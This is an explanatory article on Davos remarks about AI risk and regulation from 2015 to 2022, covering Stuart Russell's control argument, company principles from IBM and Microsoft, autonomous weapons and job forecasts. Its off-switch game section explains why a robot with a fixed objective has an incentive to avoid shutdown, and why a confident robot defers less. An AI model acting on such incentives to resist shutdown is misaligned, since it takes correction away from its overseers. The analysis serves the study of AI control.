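# What AI leaders said about risk and regulation at Davos, 2015 to 2022

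## The Davos meetings and the state of AI before ChatGPT

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Geneba-based organisation that brings together politicians, company executives, academics and campaigners. Its best-known event is the Annual Meeting, normally held each January in the Swiss mountain town of Davos. Klaus Schwab founded the Forum and chaired it throughout the years 2015 to 2022. In those years, before the chatbot ChatGPT made artificial intelligence (AI) widely discussed, speakers at Davos took three different positions on it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that research on controlling advanced AI had to start immediately. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Ginni Rometty of IBM stressed shared gains and company principles, with some regulation. Sundar Pichai of Google called AI more profound than fire or electricity and asked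 for proportionate worldwide rules.

The Forum makes no laws, signs no treaties and has no power over the people who attend. The Swiss government recognised it in 2015 as the "International Organization for Public-Private Cooperation", according to a Davos supplement in The Japan Times (2016), but its influence comes from its guest list. For January 2016, it announced more than 40 heads of state and government, along with 2,500 leaders from business and society (World Economic Forum, 2016). The theme that year was the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", Schwab's name for a simultaneous wave of digital, physical and biological technologies. For its fiftieth meeting, the Forum expected nearly 3,000 participants from 117 countries, including 53 heads of state (World Economic Forum, *Who's coming to Davos 2020, and everything else you need to know*, 2020).

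### Panels, IdeasLabs, interviews and breakfasts

The most public format is the televised panel, which the Forum often produces with a broadcaster or magazine. The Japanese broadcaster NHK was the partner for the World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015), an hour-long, on-the-record session streamed live on the web. A year later the South Korean channel Arirang was the partner for the Forum's *The State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which its chief anchor moderated. TIME magazine was the partner for a 2015 panel on robots in war, which Stop Killer Robots' *Experts on killer robots at Davos* (2015) described the next day. By 2018 the Forum planned to stream over 120 sessions to the public, according to its *Your day-by-day guide to Davos 2018* (2018).

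In an IdeasLab, several researchers from one university present short ideas and then debate them with the audience. The 2017 sessions ran for 75 minutes, and the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting 2017 Programme* (2017) does not mark them for streaming. Robohub's *Robotics, AI in the spotlight at #WEF15 World Economic Forum* (2015) lists two labs on intelligent machines at the 2015 meeting. Berkeley's lab covered topics from eighteenth-century automata and self-driving cars to "the realities of artificial superintelligence", and included Russell, the roboticist Ken Goldberg and two psychologists. Carnegie Mellon University's lab covered worker robots, disaster response and who controls the robots.

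"An Insight, An Idea" is a one-to-one interview of 30 to 45 minutes. The format predates the AI debate and already had its own symbol in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting 2013 Programme* (2013). In 2017 the guests included the singer Shakira and the philosopher Michael Sandel, and journalists conducted most of the interviews. But Schwab himself was the other speaker when Google's co-founder appeared in the World Economic Forum's *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin* (2017), and again in its *An Insight, An Idea with Sundar Pichai* (2018).

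Companies also run events around the official programme. A correspondent for Fortune (2017) described queuing at security at seven in the morning for a breakfast discussion of AI. The consultancy McKinsey hosted it, and the guests included Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Bloomberg (2020) advertised a lunch for senior executives and a 7 a.m. event on corporate responsibility at IBM's venue on the main street. Most of what outsiders know about these conversations comes from guests or hosts who choose to share it.

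### How much a remark at Davos is worth

Statements made in these formats do not bind the speaker, the speaker's company or any government. The Week's *World Economic Forum* (2016) quotes a reporter who found that most chief executives stayed away from the conference centre and held half-hour meetings with clients and ministers. As many as 35 such meetings in three days was "not unusual". Statements on stage are therefore a small part of what executives tell governments at Davos, and presumably the most carefully prepared part.

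Schwab was also not a neutral interviewer. Introducing Nadella in 2022, he called Microsoft one of the Forum's most engaged strategic partners and counted 36 joint initiatives (World Economic Forum, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on the metaverse, hybrid work and leaders' changing roles*, 2022). Nadella had also co-chaired the 2016 Annual Meeting (World Economic Forum, 2016). Schwab could still ask an awkward question, as in 2020, when he asked Pichai whether Google might become too powerful. Pichai answered that Google would do well only if others did well alongside it (Madhyamam, *We will do well only if others with us do well*, 2020).

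Remarks also reach the public in condensed form. On the day of the 2017 panel with Nadella and Rometty, the World Economic Forum's press office issued *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Designed to Augment Human Ability and Opportunity* (2017), which reduces the subject to one "overarching principle" that is easy to agree with but hard to check: technology should add to what people can do and not replace them.

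A Davos remark is weak evidence of what a company would later do. It is better evidence of what its chief executive wanted ministers, investors and rivals to hear that January, and because it is dated, later readers can compare it with the company's conduct. Russell, by contrast, had no AI product to sell. He used the meeting mainly to reach people who would never read a computer science paper.

### AI as the audience knew it

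At Davos in 2015 and 2016, AI mostly meant deep learning. A deep learning system is a network made of many layers of simple computing units. Its developers give it a very large number of examples, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between units after each one, until the network's answers are mostly right. The basic idea was decades old and had long produced disappointing results. Brin told the 2017 meeting that when he trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s, "everybody knew that AI didn't work", and that he had paid no attention to it (World Economic Forum, *Google co-founder Sergey Brin*, 2017). By 2017, Google used deep networks in search, photos and advertising. Deep learning was also improving machine translation, speech recognition and image labelling.

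The 2016 panel gives a fair sample of what seemed impressive in AI at the time. The panel agreed that AI systems were learning from large data sets and getting better at reading emotions from faces and language, Bloomberg (2016) reported. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, pointed to software that processed legal documents, according to Constellation Research's *World Economic Forum Highlights the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Self-driving cars had been widely covered in the news the year before, but they were still test vehicles. Moore also expected AI to take over more and more of what people had credited to human ingenuity, as quoted in Science|Business' *Hope and fear over artificial intelligence* (2016). An example came soon after, in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Experts thought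 the result had come a decade early, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*.

Each of these systems was built for a single task. AlphaGo, for example, could not translate a sentence. *General AI*, by contrast, means a system able to do most intellectual tasks that a person can. Nobody had one, but some people were openly trying to build it. CERN's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Science* (2015), the notice for a lecture by DeepMind's chief executive, introduces DeepMind as the world's leading "General Artificial Intelligence" company. That label described the firm's aim, not anything it could sell.

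Speakers at Davos used "AI" to mean both general AI and single-task systems, so the distinction matters when reading the record. The 2016 panel was asked how close technology had come to simulating or overtaking human intelligence, which is a question about general AI, but most of the examples that reporters noted were single-task products. Some of the disagreement in the following years looks like a real difference over risk, but some seems to come from one person talking about a system that might exist decades later while another talked about that year's software.

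According to Business Today's (2021) summary of his talk, Pichai said in January 2021 that AI was at a very early stage and thought it would take 10 to 15 years to play a part in solving the big problems. In May 2022 Nadella told Schwab that large models built with Microsoft's partner OpenAI were showing "real emergent intelligence". He named GPT-3, which was trained to continue text and handled nothing else, and said that once-separate work on speech, language and vision was coming together. His evidence was Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. Nadella said such models were generating 30% of the code for anybody working in Visual Studio and GitHub, Microsoft's programming products. Copilot was still in a limited preview that month, so the figure can only have described the programmers who had access to it. He also thought a "copilot for every cognitive task" was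 within reach.

In May 2022, developers could build on GPT-3, but there was no general-purpose chatbot that a delegate could open on a phone. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, on 30 November.

### The sessions

Because of the pandemic, the Forum moved its January 2021 gathering online. Pichai spoke there in the World Economic Forum's *An Insight, An Idea with Sundar Pichai*, this time with the journalist Miriam Meckel. Arise News' *Google and Alphabet CEO Discuss 2021 Prospects Amid Pandemic* (2021) dates the talk to a Thursday, so it took place on 28 January. In January 2022 the Forum held another online programme, with addresses by Xi Jinping and Narendra Modi. The Annual Meeting itself followed on 22–26 May, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Meeting Preliminary Programme* (2022). Nadella spoke at that meeting, and the World Economic Forum's *A Conversation with Satya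 Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2022) is a 35-minute recording that supplements the transcript. The meeting also included a session on safeguards and international cooperation, the World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI for Societal Gains* (2022). The Forum had held a press conference on a similar subject two years earlier, the World Economic Forum's *How to Implement Responsible AI* (2020).

The 2017 programme lists Zhang Ya-Qin, president of the Chinese search company Baidu, on the panel with Nadella and Rometty. The later session page, the World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists the entrepreneur Ron Gutman but not Zhang. The table follows the session page because it was made after the event and is more likely to show who took part. Session pages can also give the wrong jobs for speakers. The 2016 page lists Moore at Google and Zhang at Tsinghua University, posts they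 took later. insideHPC's *The State of Artificial Intelligence in 2016* (2016) lists them at Carnegie Mellon and Baidu, where they worked at the time.

The table lists a selection of sessions, none of them from 2019. Six sessions were about AI on 17 January 2017 alone. The table leaves out anyone a source names as a panel's moderator but includes interviewers.

| Date | Session | Speakers | Question or subject | Source |
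|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Jan 2015 | Panel with TIME | Angela Kane, Roger Carr, Stuart Russell, Alan Winfield | What if robots go to war? | Stop Killer Robots |
| 22 Jan 2015 | A Brave New World? | Rodney Brooks, Anthony Goldbloom, Hiroko Kuniya, Hiroaki Nakanishi, Kenneth Roth, Stuart Russell | How will AI, smart sensors and social technology change our lives? | World Economic Forum |
| Jan 2015 | Human vs Artificial Intelligence (Berkeley IdeasLab) | Ken Goldberg, Alison Gopnik, Robert Knight, Stuart Russell | Will machines make better decisions than people? | Robohub |
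| Jan 2015 | Robots vs Humans (Carnegie Mellon IdeasLab) | Justine Cassell, Illah Nourbakhsh, Anthony Stentz, William Whittaker | Do the risks of advanced robotics outweigh the opportunities? | Robohub |
| 20 Jan 2016 | The State of Artificial Intelligence | Matthew Grob, Andrew Moore, Stuart Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin | How close is technology to simulating or overtaking human intelligence? | World Economic Forum |
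| 17 Jan 2017 | World-Changing Technology: Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Robotics | Mary Cummings, Demis Hassabis, Vishal Sikka | Briefing for executives on the state of the field | World Economic Forum |
| 17 Jan 2017 | Tipping Point: Intelligent Killing Machines | Mary Cummings, Stuart Russell | What if a war crimes indictment in 2025 centres on an AI-controlled weapon? | World Economic Forum |
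| 17 Jan 2017 | Governing Disruption: Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Robotics | David Kenny, Corinna Lathan, Stuart Russell | Which values does AI challenge, and what designs or institutions could respond? | World Economic Forum |
| 17 Jan 2017 | Artificial Intelligence | Ron Gutman, Joichi Ito, Satya Nadella, Ginni Rometty | How can industry build principles and standards that benefit society into its products? | World Economic Forum |
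| 19 Jan 2017 | An Insight, An Idea | Sergey Brin, Klaus Schwab | Leadership, entrepreneurship, the Fourth Industrial Revolution | World Economic Forum |
| 24 Jan 2018 | An Insight, An Idea | Sundar Pichai, Klaus Schwab | The age of AI, the open web, technology's impact on society | World Economic Forum |
| 21 Jan 2020 | Press conference: How to Implement Responsible AI | No names on the page | As in the title | World Economic Forum |
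| 22 Jan 2020 | Conversation with Pichai | Sundar Pichai, Klaus Schwab | Google's power and its plans | Madhyamam |
| 28 Jan 2021 (online) | An Insight, An Idea | Sundar Pichai, Miriam Meckel | The year ahead in the pandemic | World Economic Forum |
| May 2022 | A Conversation with Satya Nadella | Satya Nadella, Klaus Schwab | Leadership, new technology, regulation, security | World Economic Forum |
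| May 2022 | Responsible AI for Societal Gains | No names on the page | How can leaders set safeguards on AI and cooperate across borders? | World Economic Forum |

### Laboratory heads and the Forum's councils

Most of the people in the table who ran AI businesses (Pichai, Nadella, Rometty and Zhang) headed large companies with their own AI research. The only head of a dedicated AI laboratory is Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. The 2017 programme lists him for half an hour at 8.30 a.m., shared with two others, in a side venue two minutes' walk from the Congress Centre. It doesn't mention a livestream. His co-founder Suleyman was at the McKinsey breakfast that week.

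The named speakers include nobody from OpenAI, founded in December 2015, or Anthropic, founded in 2021. People from either company may still have attended Davos or spoken there. Session numbers in the 2017 programme run past 400, and two of the sessions in the table have no named speakers. In 2022, Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's partner, spoke about OpenAI's work on stage.

The Forum also had standing expert groups, including a Global Agenda Council on artificial intelligence and robotics, with Russell as vice-chair. According to Robohub's 2015 list, Cassell of Carnegie Mellon and Lathan, who chaired the engineering company AnthroTronix, were also members. All three led discussions at that year's meeting, Lathan alongside the Archbishop of Dublin in a session on whether people or their technologies would be masters. By January 2017 the programme referred instead to Global Future Councils,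 which supplied the "Tipping Point" sessions. In these, participants were to imagine a specific event in 2025 and say how business, government and civil society should prepare.

These councils could do little more than advise and put topics on the agenda, but the Forum did take up bold topics. In September 2015, at its separate meeting in Dalian, China, it held *What If* (2015), a panel on machines that outsmart everyone. The question in its description was what would follow if machine intelligence advanced beyond its creators' control, which is close to the question Russell had been bringing to Davos.

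## The case for starting research on controlling AI at once

In January 2015, the month of his first Davos meeting, Russell drafted an open letter and became its first signatory. The letter recommended research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Thousands of people signed it, including researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for money contributed by Elon Musk, the 37th signatory, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert*. Russell wanted more research of this kind and did not ask anyone to stop building AI, though some people in Davos replied as if he had.

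### A few breakthroughs, at no known date

Of the Davos speakers, Russell made the argument most fully, on the 2016 panel. He said that general AI might need just a few breakthroughs, and that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, did not help predict this. Insurance Journal reported that he granted the risks from systems more intelligent than people were "not immediate", but said work on controlling them had to start now. According to Science|Business, he said that if people knew a giant asteroid would hit the Earth in 75 years, they would start working on the problem right away.

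Russell's asteroid comparison shows why a distant date is a poor reason to wait when the harm would be enormous and preparation may take a long time. But it is too favourable to his case, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and would know when it would arrive and roughly how big it was. Russell's own premise was that nobody can make such predictions about general AI. A fairer comparison would be an asteroid that might arrive in ten years or in two hundred, and might miss.

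The argument also depends on people being able to do useful work on control before the systems in question exist, a point Russell mostly left unsaid in Davos. His later research is largely an attempt to show that they can.

### The car that follows rules without knowing why

The *control problem* is how people can keep systems more capable than themselves under control and acting in their interest. Russell worked on the part of it called *value alignment*, which means making a system's objectives match what people want. The Cambridge research centre CSER noted that in an interview from Davos he separated value alignment from the other AI story in the news, the effect on jobs.

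His example on the 2016 panel was a self-driving car, whose rules specify what to do but not why. "The car doesn't know that people don't like being crashed into," he said. When a cyclist came towards Google's test car on the wrong side, its software couldn't determine which of the two was in the wrong place. A human driver slows down without consulting the rules about lanes, because she knows their purpose.

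Leaving something out of a system's objective does limited damage in a car, which can only steer, accelerate and brake. The omission matters more in a more capable system, which has more ways of meeting its objective. In *The promises and perils of AI*, a Forum podcast transcript by Pomeroy, Russell gave the example of a machine told to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a very efficient chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Its owners tell it to preserve the oxygen, and the next reaction poisons the fish. They tell it to protect the fish, and the seaweed dies. Russell didn't think anyone could list everything the machine would need to protect.

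Russell thought social media companies already had a version of this problem. Their algorithms maximise clicks, and he argued that the best way to do this in the long run is to show people a sequence of material that makes their clicks more predictable. He had less evidence for this than for the general point. He relied on mathematical models and a few data sets, which he called suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the data that could settle the question.

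### A machine with a reason to ask

By the time of that podcast, Radio Davos' *Rise of the machines* (6 January 2022), Russell was proposing a remedy with three principles. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, meaning people's ranking of all possible futures. The machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the evidence about them.

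These are instructions to researchers on how to set up the mathematics, unlike the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which the robots in his stories consult as they act. Russell said a car that strictly obeyed Asimov's first law, never to let a person come to harm, would never leave the garage, because nobody can guarantee safety on a road.

Russell and three co-authors had already worked out the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a robot that is considering an action without knowing what the action is worth to the person it serves. The robot can act at once without asking, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

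Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Drop the action | 0 | 0 |
| Announce it and accept a veto | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | +6 |

Waiting is the best choice because the person can veto the action if it would turn out badly and allow it if it would turn out well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of two quantities: the expected gain the robot would forgo by switching itself off (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss it would risk by acting alone (here 0.4 × 20 = 8). Both are above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Such a robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch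 alone, provided the person chooses rationally.

A conventional robot with a fixed objective generally has an incentive to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't complete its task while it is off. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

The example assumes that the person knows exactly what the action is worth and always vetoes a bad one, and that asking is free and causes no delay. It also assumes that the robot describes its plan accurately, has sensible probabilities, and really does aim to benefit the person. That last condition is much of what the control problem is about, and engineers would still have to achieve it.

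The first assumption is the easiest to relax. If the person makes the wrong call a fixed share of the time, whether the action would turn out well or badly, the robot in the example still does best by asking until that share reaches about 43%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, with a 5% chance of −20, acting at once has an expected value of 8.5. Asking a person who is wrong one time in ten has an expected value of 8.45, so the robot acts without asking.

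Sometimes a machine is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The result is still awkward, because the third principle has the machine learn people's preferences from what they do, and as it becomes less uncertain about those preferences, it has less reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and human error, on the ground that the original assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) restates the problem that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational.

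Russell raised the further difficulty that a machine could satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are already satisfied. Designers can't simply forbid a machine to influence anyone's preferences, because reading a newspaper does that too. He said moral philosophy had no good answer on which influences to allow.

The off-switch result suggests that early work on control was possible, at least in theory. It identifies a design error, certainty about the objective, that engineers can make in simple systems as well as in very capable ones. But the theorem is about a machine that calculates explicitly with probabilities over human values. Today's large language models don't work that way, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

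### The baby that played Atari

Russell used a DeepMind result to show how fast AI was advancing. He told the 2016 panel that engineers had given a new learning system some Atari video games, and that although it started with no knowledge, "within a few hours" it could play most of them at a superhuman level. Parents might be a little concerned, he said, if their newborn did that in an afternoon. He had told Quanta Magazine in March 2015 that they would think the baby was possessed.

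The system was the deep Q-network, or DQN. It received the screen pixels, the available moves and the score, and training adjusted the network towards moves that led to higher scores later. It also stored past stretches of play and trained on samples from them repeatedly. When the researchers turned this replay off, performance fell severely.

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), summarising the results for DeepMind in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that the system beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, it scored above 75% in more than half of the games. The result is remarkable but falls short of what Russell told his audience, since three-quarters of a professional's level isn't superhuman.

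"A few hours" was also generous. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) describes an Atari experiment of 200 million frames, which is more than 38 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. The computation took 25 hours on a single graphics card, and 9 hours after it was reorganised. DeepMind also trained a new network for each game, using the same design, so no single "baby" learned them all. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

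One learning procedure, with the same settings throughout, handled boxing, car racing and shooting games. The procedure was fairly general, even though each trained network was not. The games also supplied a score that captured the whole objective. The world outside games has no such score, which is the problem Russell was describing with his car example.

### Gopnik, Veloso and Suleyman

According to Youth Time, Alison Gopnik, the psychologist who shared the Berkeley IdeasLab with Russell in 2015, thought that computers might become smart some day but could not yet match a two-year-old. The Atari result, published a month later, strengthens her reply. Kumaran and Hassabis remark that people pick up Breakout, a brick-breaking game, quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall. DQN had no such knowledge and carried over little of use from one game to the next. If closing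 the gap between DQN and a toddler is a deep scientific problem, then nobody in 2015 knew what general AI would look like, and researchers trying to control it were guessing at its design. This is a good objection to the step that Russell left unsaid, but it doesn't answer his point about dates, because Gopnik allowed that smart machines might come.

Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, challenged the premise that smarter machines are a risk. "Are we in the business of mistrusting smarter people?" she asked in Swissinfo's *Smart robots divide opinion in Davos*. She wanted robots that could invest her money better than she did, and she worried that scare stories would discourage children from entering the field. People hand over decisions every day to doctors and pilots who know more than they do, and are better off for it. Russell had told his audience it was "just common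 sense" that having smarter things around could pose a risk, and Veloso's argument is stronger than that version of his.

Veloso's argument is weaker against the oceans example. Patients trust a clever doctor partly because they have reason to think the doctor wants them to recover, and value alignment is supposed to provide that reason. Veloso's own safety method was close to Russell's. Her university had robots that stopped and asked for human help when they reached boundaries set by programmers. Unlike Russell's method, this requires programmers to foresee the boundaries, which brings back the problem of the endless list.

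The most authoritative reply on timing came from inside the industry. Murray (2017) reports in *Davos, AI and a New Social Contract* that Mustafa Suleyman told the McKinsey breakfast in January 2017 that he was "pretty sure" general AI was possible and that it would take "probably six or seven decades", which means between 2077 and 2087. Suleyman had co-founded the company that produced the Atari result, so he understood why people were excited. If he was right, there was a case for leaving most of the control research to later researchers, who would know more about the systems they had to control. Yet his estimate is slightly shorter than the 75 years in Russell's asteroid comparison, so the two men could have agreed on the date and still disagreed about what to do in 2017.

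Sergey Brin's interview in the same week, in which he admitted to having ignored deep learning, gives a reason to be wary of all such figures. In 2011 he was running Google X, the division for ambitious long-term projects, which included the research team Google Brain. When Jeff Dean, one of the team's leaders, told him that the computer had made a picture of a cat, Brin brushed him off, the World Economic Forum reported. Six years later Google relied on that team's work. One anecdote proves little, and AI researchers are at least as well known for being too optimistic as for being too pessimistic. Still, Brin was among the people best placed to judge AI's progress, and he got a six-year forecast badly wrong, so it is hard to put much weight on a sixty-year one.

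Nearly ten years later, in late 2026, a single AI model can hold a conversation, translate, write software and prove new theorems. People disagree about whether to call that general AI, but it is far more than anyone would expect from the first decade of a six- or seven-decade project, so Suleyman's estimate now looks much too long. Gopnik's description was fair for 2015 but no longer holds, at least for work done in language and symbols.

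Russell's dates weren't good either. Youth Time reported that he predicted in 2015 that robots would overtake people in the near future, but it didn't quote him saying so. In the 2022 podcast, less than eleven months before ChatGPT, he put the median expert forecast at around 2045 and called himself "a little more on the conservative side". He expected the field to need several Einsteins. He was also arguably too quick to dismiss hardware trends as a guide, since much of the later progress came from training larger networks with more computing power. But his case for an early start rested on the claim that nobody, himself included, could predict the date, and that claim held up.

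### Weapons that select their own targets

Russell also warned in Davos about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision. These weapons required no breakthrough, because engineers could build them from parts that already existed.

Kenneth Roth, the director of Human Rights Watch, raised the subject of autonomous weapons on the televised panel of January 2015. He said that a person had to judge whether a child stumbling towards the front line was lost or a suicide bomber. Russell added that such weapons would cut the average life span of a human combatant on the battlefield to "about 10 seconds". *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite* (Carter, 2015) gives no basis for this figure. That July, Stephen Hawking and others signed a second open letter, which said that autonomous weapons were feasible within years and called for a ban on offensive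 ones "beyond meaningful human control".

The full debate, "What If: Robots Go to War?", took place on 21 January 2016. The Christian Science Monitor's *Saving humanity from killer robots starts today, say scientists* called it the first time the Annual Meeting had considered the subject, but Roth had already raised it at an earlier meeting. Russell described small quadcopters with sensors and weapons that could pick out and kill particular people or whole groups. He thought they could be built within a few years if anyone wanted them. He asked how a weapon would know not to shoot a pilot parachuting to the ground after ejecting.

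But he believed that strategic arguments, rather than ethical ones, would "win the day," according to *Stop killer robots before it is too late, scientists tell Davos forum* (Sailhan, 2016). The United States had given up biological weapons because almost anybody might one day use them, and he hoped governments would reason the same way about robots.

Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief until 2015, was more pessimistic. She said that only a few advanced countries were developing the technology, that many other countries didn't understand it, and that "it may be too late". Alan Winfield, a professor of electronic engineering, objected that autonomous weapons take moral responsibility away from people, and added that robots behave chaotically in chaotic environments.

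The most interesting speaker was Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, because his industry had money at stake. He spoke of a $40 billion industry working on autonomous weapons in 40 countries. But he wanted a human to decide when each weapon was used and to be able to stop it afterwards, in effect an off switch. Carr asked governments to set the limits. He does not promise in any of the three news accounts that BAE would set its own. Pichai later called for AI to be demilitarised.

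Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best case against a ban, though he made it to The Christian Science Monitor in 2015 and not in Davos. He argued that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian deaths and that a ban in advance would throw that chance away. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, since human soldiers under fire make terrible mistakes. Arkin also accepted a moratorium on deployment until the machines had shown that they could outdo people "from an ethical perspective", so in 2016 he and the campaigners wanted much the same thing in practice. They would disagree once a weapon passed his test. Such a weapon would resolve Roth's worry about the child, but not Winfield's about responsibility. Russell's worry about who gets hold of the weapons would also remain, because an accurate weapon is just as easy to copy as a clumsy one.

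Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them. Before the conference of November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists accused the United States as well of resisting stronger language. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in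 a few conflict zones, though not yet widely.

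## The case for shared gains, company principles and limits on facial recognition

On 18 January 2016, two days before Russell's panel on the state of AI, the World Economic Forum published a press release, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016). It forecast that 15 economies would lose 7.1 million jobs by 2020 to what it called disruptive change and gain only 2 million, a net loss of about 5 million.

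### A forecast by personnel chiefs

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) explains where the numbers came from. In the first half of 2015 the Forum asked personnel chiefs and other senior executives at large employers how jobs in their industries would change by 2020. It got answers from 371 companies with more than 13 million employees. It then applied their percentage estimates to everyone doing the same kind of work in the 15 economies. For example, the companies expected office and administrative jobs to shrink by 4.91%. About 97 million people held such jobs, which gives a loss of nearly 4.8 million, or two thirds of the total.

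The totals scale up a survey of opinion among big firms to cover employers such as corner shops and town halls. The Forum also had no comparable data on the jobs of China's 770 million workers, so the totals seem to leave China out. A net loss of 5.1 million jobs is less than half of one percent of the remaining workforce of roughly 1.1 billion.

Very little of the forecast was about AI. The companies attributed the losses in office work to mobile internet, cloud computing and data analysis, among other things, and they did not expect AI to be advanced enough by 2020 to affect employment widely. On the 2016 panel, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon predicted a much larger effect. He said AI was so far removing only "the boring parts of white collar work", but he foresaw "quite terrifying changes", with fewer people working in law and medicine. Science|Business quotes no date or number from him.

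### The 2017 panel and IBM's principles

On 17 January 2017, Rometty and Nadella joined Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, and the health entrepreneur Ron Gutman to discuss what companies should do about AI. Rometty said people would want to know who had designed an AI system, how, and with which data. "Humans need to remain in control of it," she said, according to the World Economic Forum's account. She also described "new collar" jobs, such as cloud computing technician, which require vocational training but not necessarily a degree.

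As an example of AI already going wrong, Ito cited a face-recognition system that had failed to recognise dark faces. He attributed the failure to a lack of diversity among its engineers.

Nadella asked who should answer for decisions made by algorithms that no human wrote. When an ordinary program rejects a loan application, an investigator can find the line of code that someone wrote to reject it. A deep learning system has no such line because it learns its rule from examples. Nadella left the question open. Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for business customers gives them much of the responsibility, requiring them to test their applications and keep people overseeing them. It also forbids them to let a system make decisions about someone's job, finances or legal position without appropriate human oversight.

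Rometty came with something more definite. That day she released IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, "cognitive" being IBM's word for AI. It has three principles:

- **Purpose.** IBM's AI is there to "augment human intelligence", and it should stay under human control.
- **Transparency.** IBM will make clear when and why its products use AI, where the main data and expertise came from, and how it trained the system. Clients keep ownership of their business models and intellectual property.
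- **Skills.** IBM will help students, workers and citizens learn to work with AI and to do the new jobs it creates.

The promise about clients' property is the firmest of these, and it was also a good selling point for IBM, whose customers were other companies. The promise to augment people is hard to enforce, because software that lets one clerk do the work of two augments one clerk but also replaces another. IBM named no outside body to check whether it kept these promises. A later version of its principles adds that AI must be explainable, but has no separate principle on skills.

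IBM also stated that AI systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", and said this was based on science. If that were true, Russell's control problem would hardly arise. The claim about agency has held up poorly, since Microsoft's 2025 code has a section for customers whose systems make decisions and carry out actions with little or no human intervention.

Rometty expected laws as well as the principles. "There will be regulations and rules," she said, according to TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, though she thought the discussion was only beginning.

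### Nadella's surplus

Nadella told the panel that "we actually need AI" because "overall world GDP growth is not stellar". At the McKinsey breakfast that week, he argued that technology raises productivity, which gives society a "surplus" to spend on its biggest problems. But in recent years, he said, the gains had gone to the owners of capital and the most highly skilled. He wanted the return on capital and the return on labour to "come together", which he said would require "a new social contract".

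It was an unusual statement from the head of one of the world's most valuable companies, and the diagnosis was reasonable, but he was vague about the remedy. The only measure he mentions in the Forum's and Murray's accounts is training people for future jobs. Training helps workers who can move into better-paid work, but it doesn't change how a company divides the gains between wages and profits, which was the problem he had described. The breakfast panel also agreed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, a year after the Forum's employers had predicted a net loss from technology and other changes.

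In January 2020 he came a little closer to discussing how income is divided, when he told Schwab that he favoured a debate on chief executives' pay and the return on capital, as Onmanorama (2020) reported. In 2017 he had spoken of surplus as something society still had to share out fairly, but by May 2022 he was using the word for something closer to a benefit that customers got by buying the product. In the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2022* (2022), he says a company earns its licence to operate by creating surplus for society at large, and gives the example of Swiss small businesses that become more productive with Microsoft's help.

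### Why a company would ask for a law

Nadella's views on regulation became more specific over the same years, mainly because of facial recognition. Microsoft sold the technology, and its employees had raised concerns about it. In July 2018 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for "thoughtful government regulation" (Vanian, 2018, *Microsoft President*).

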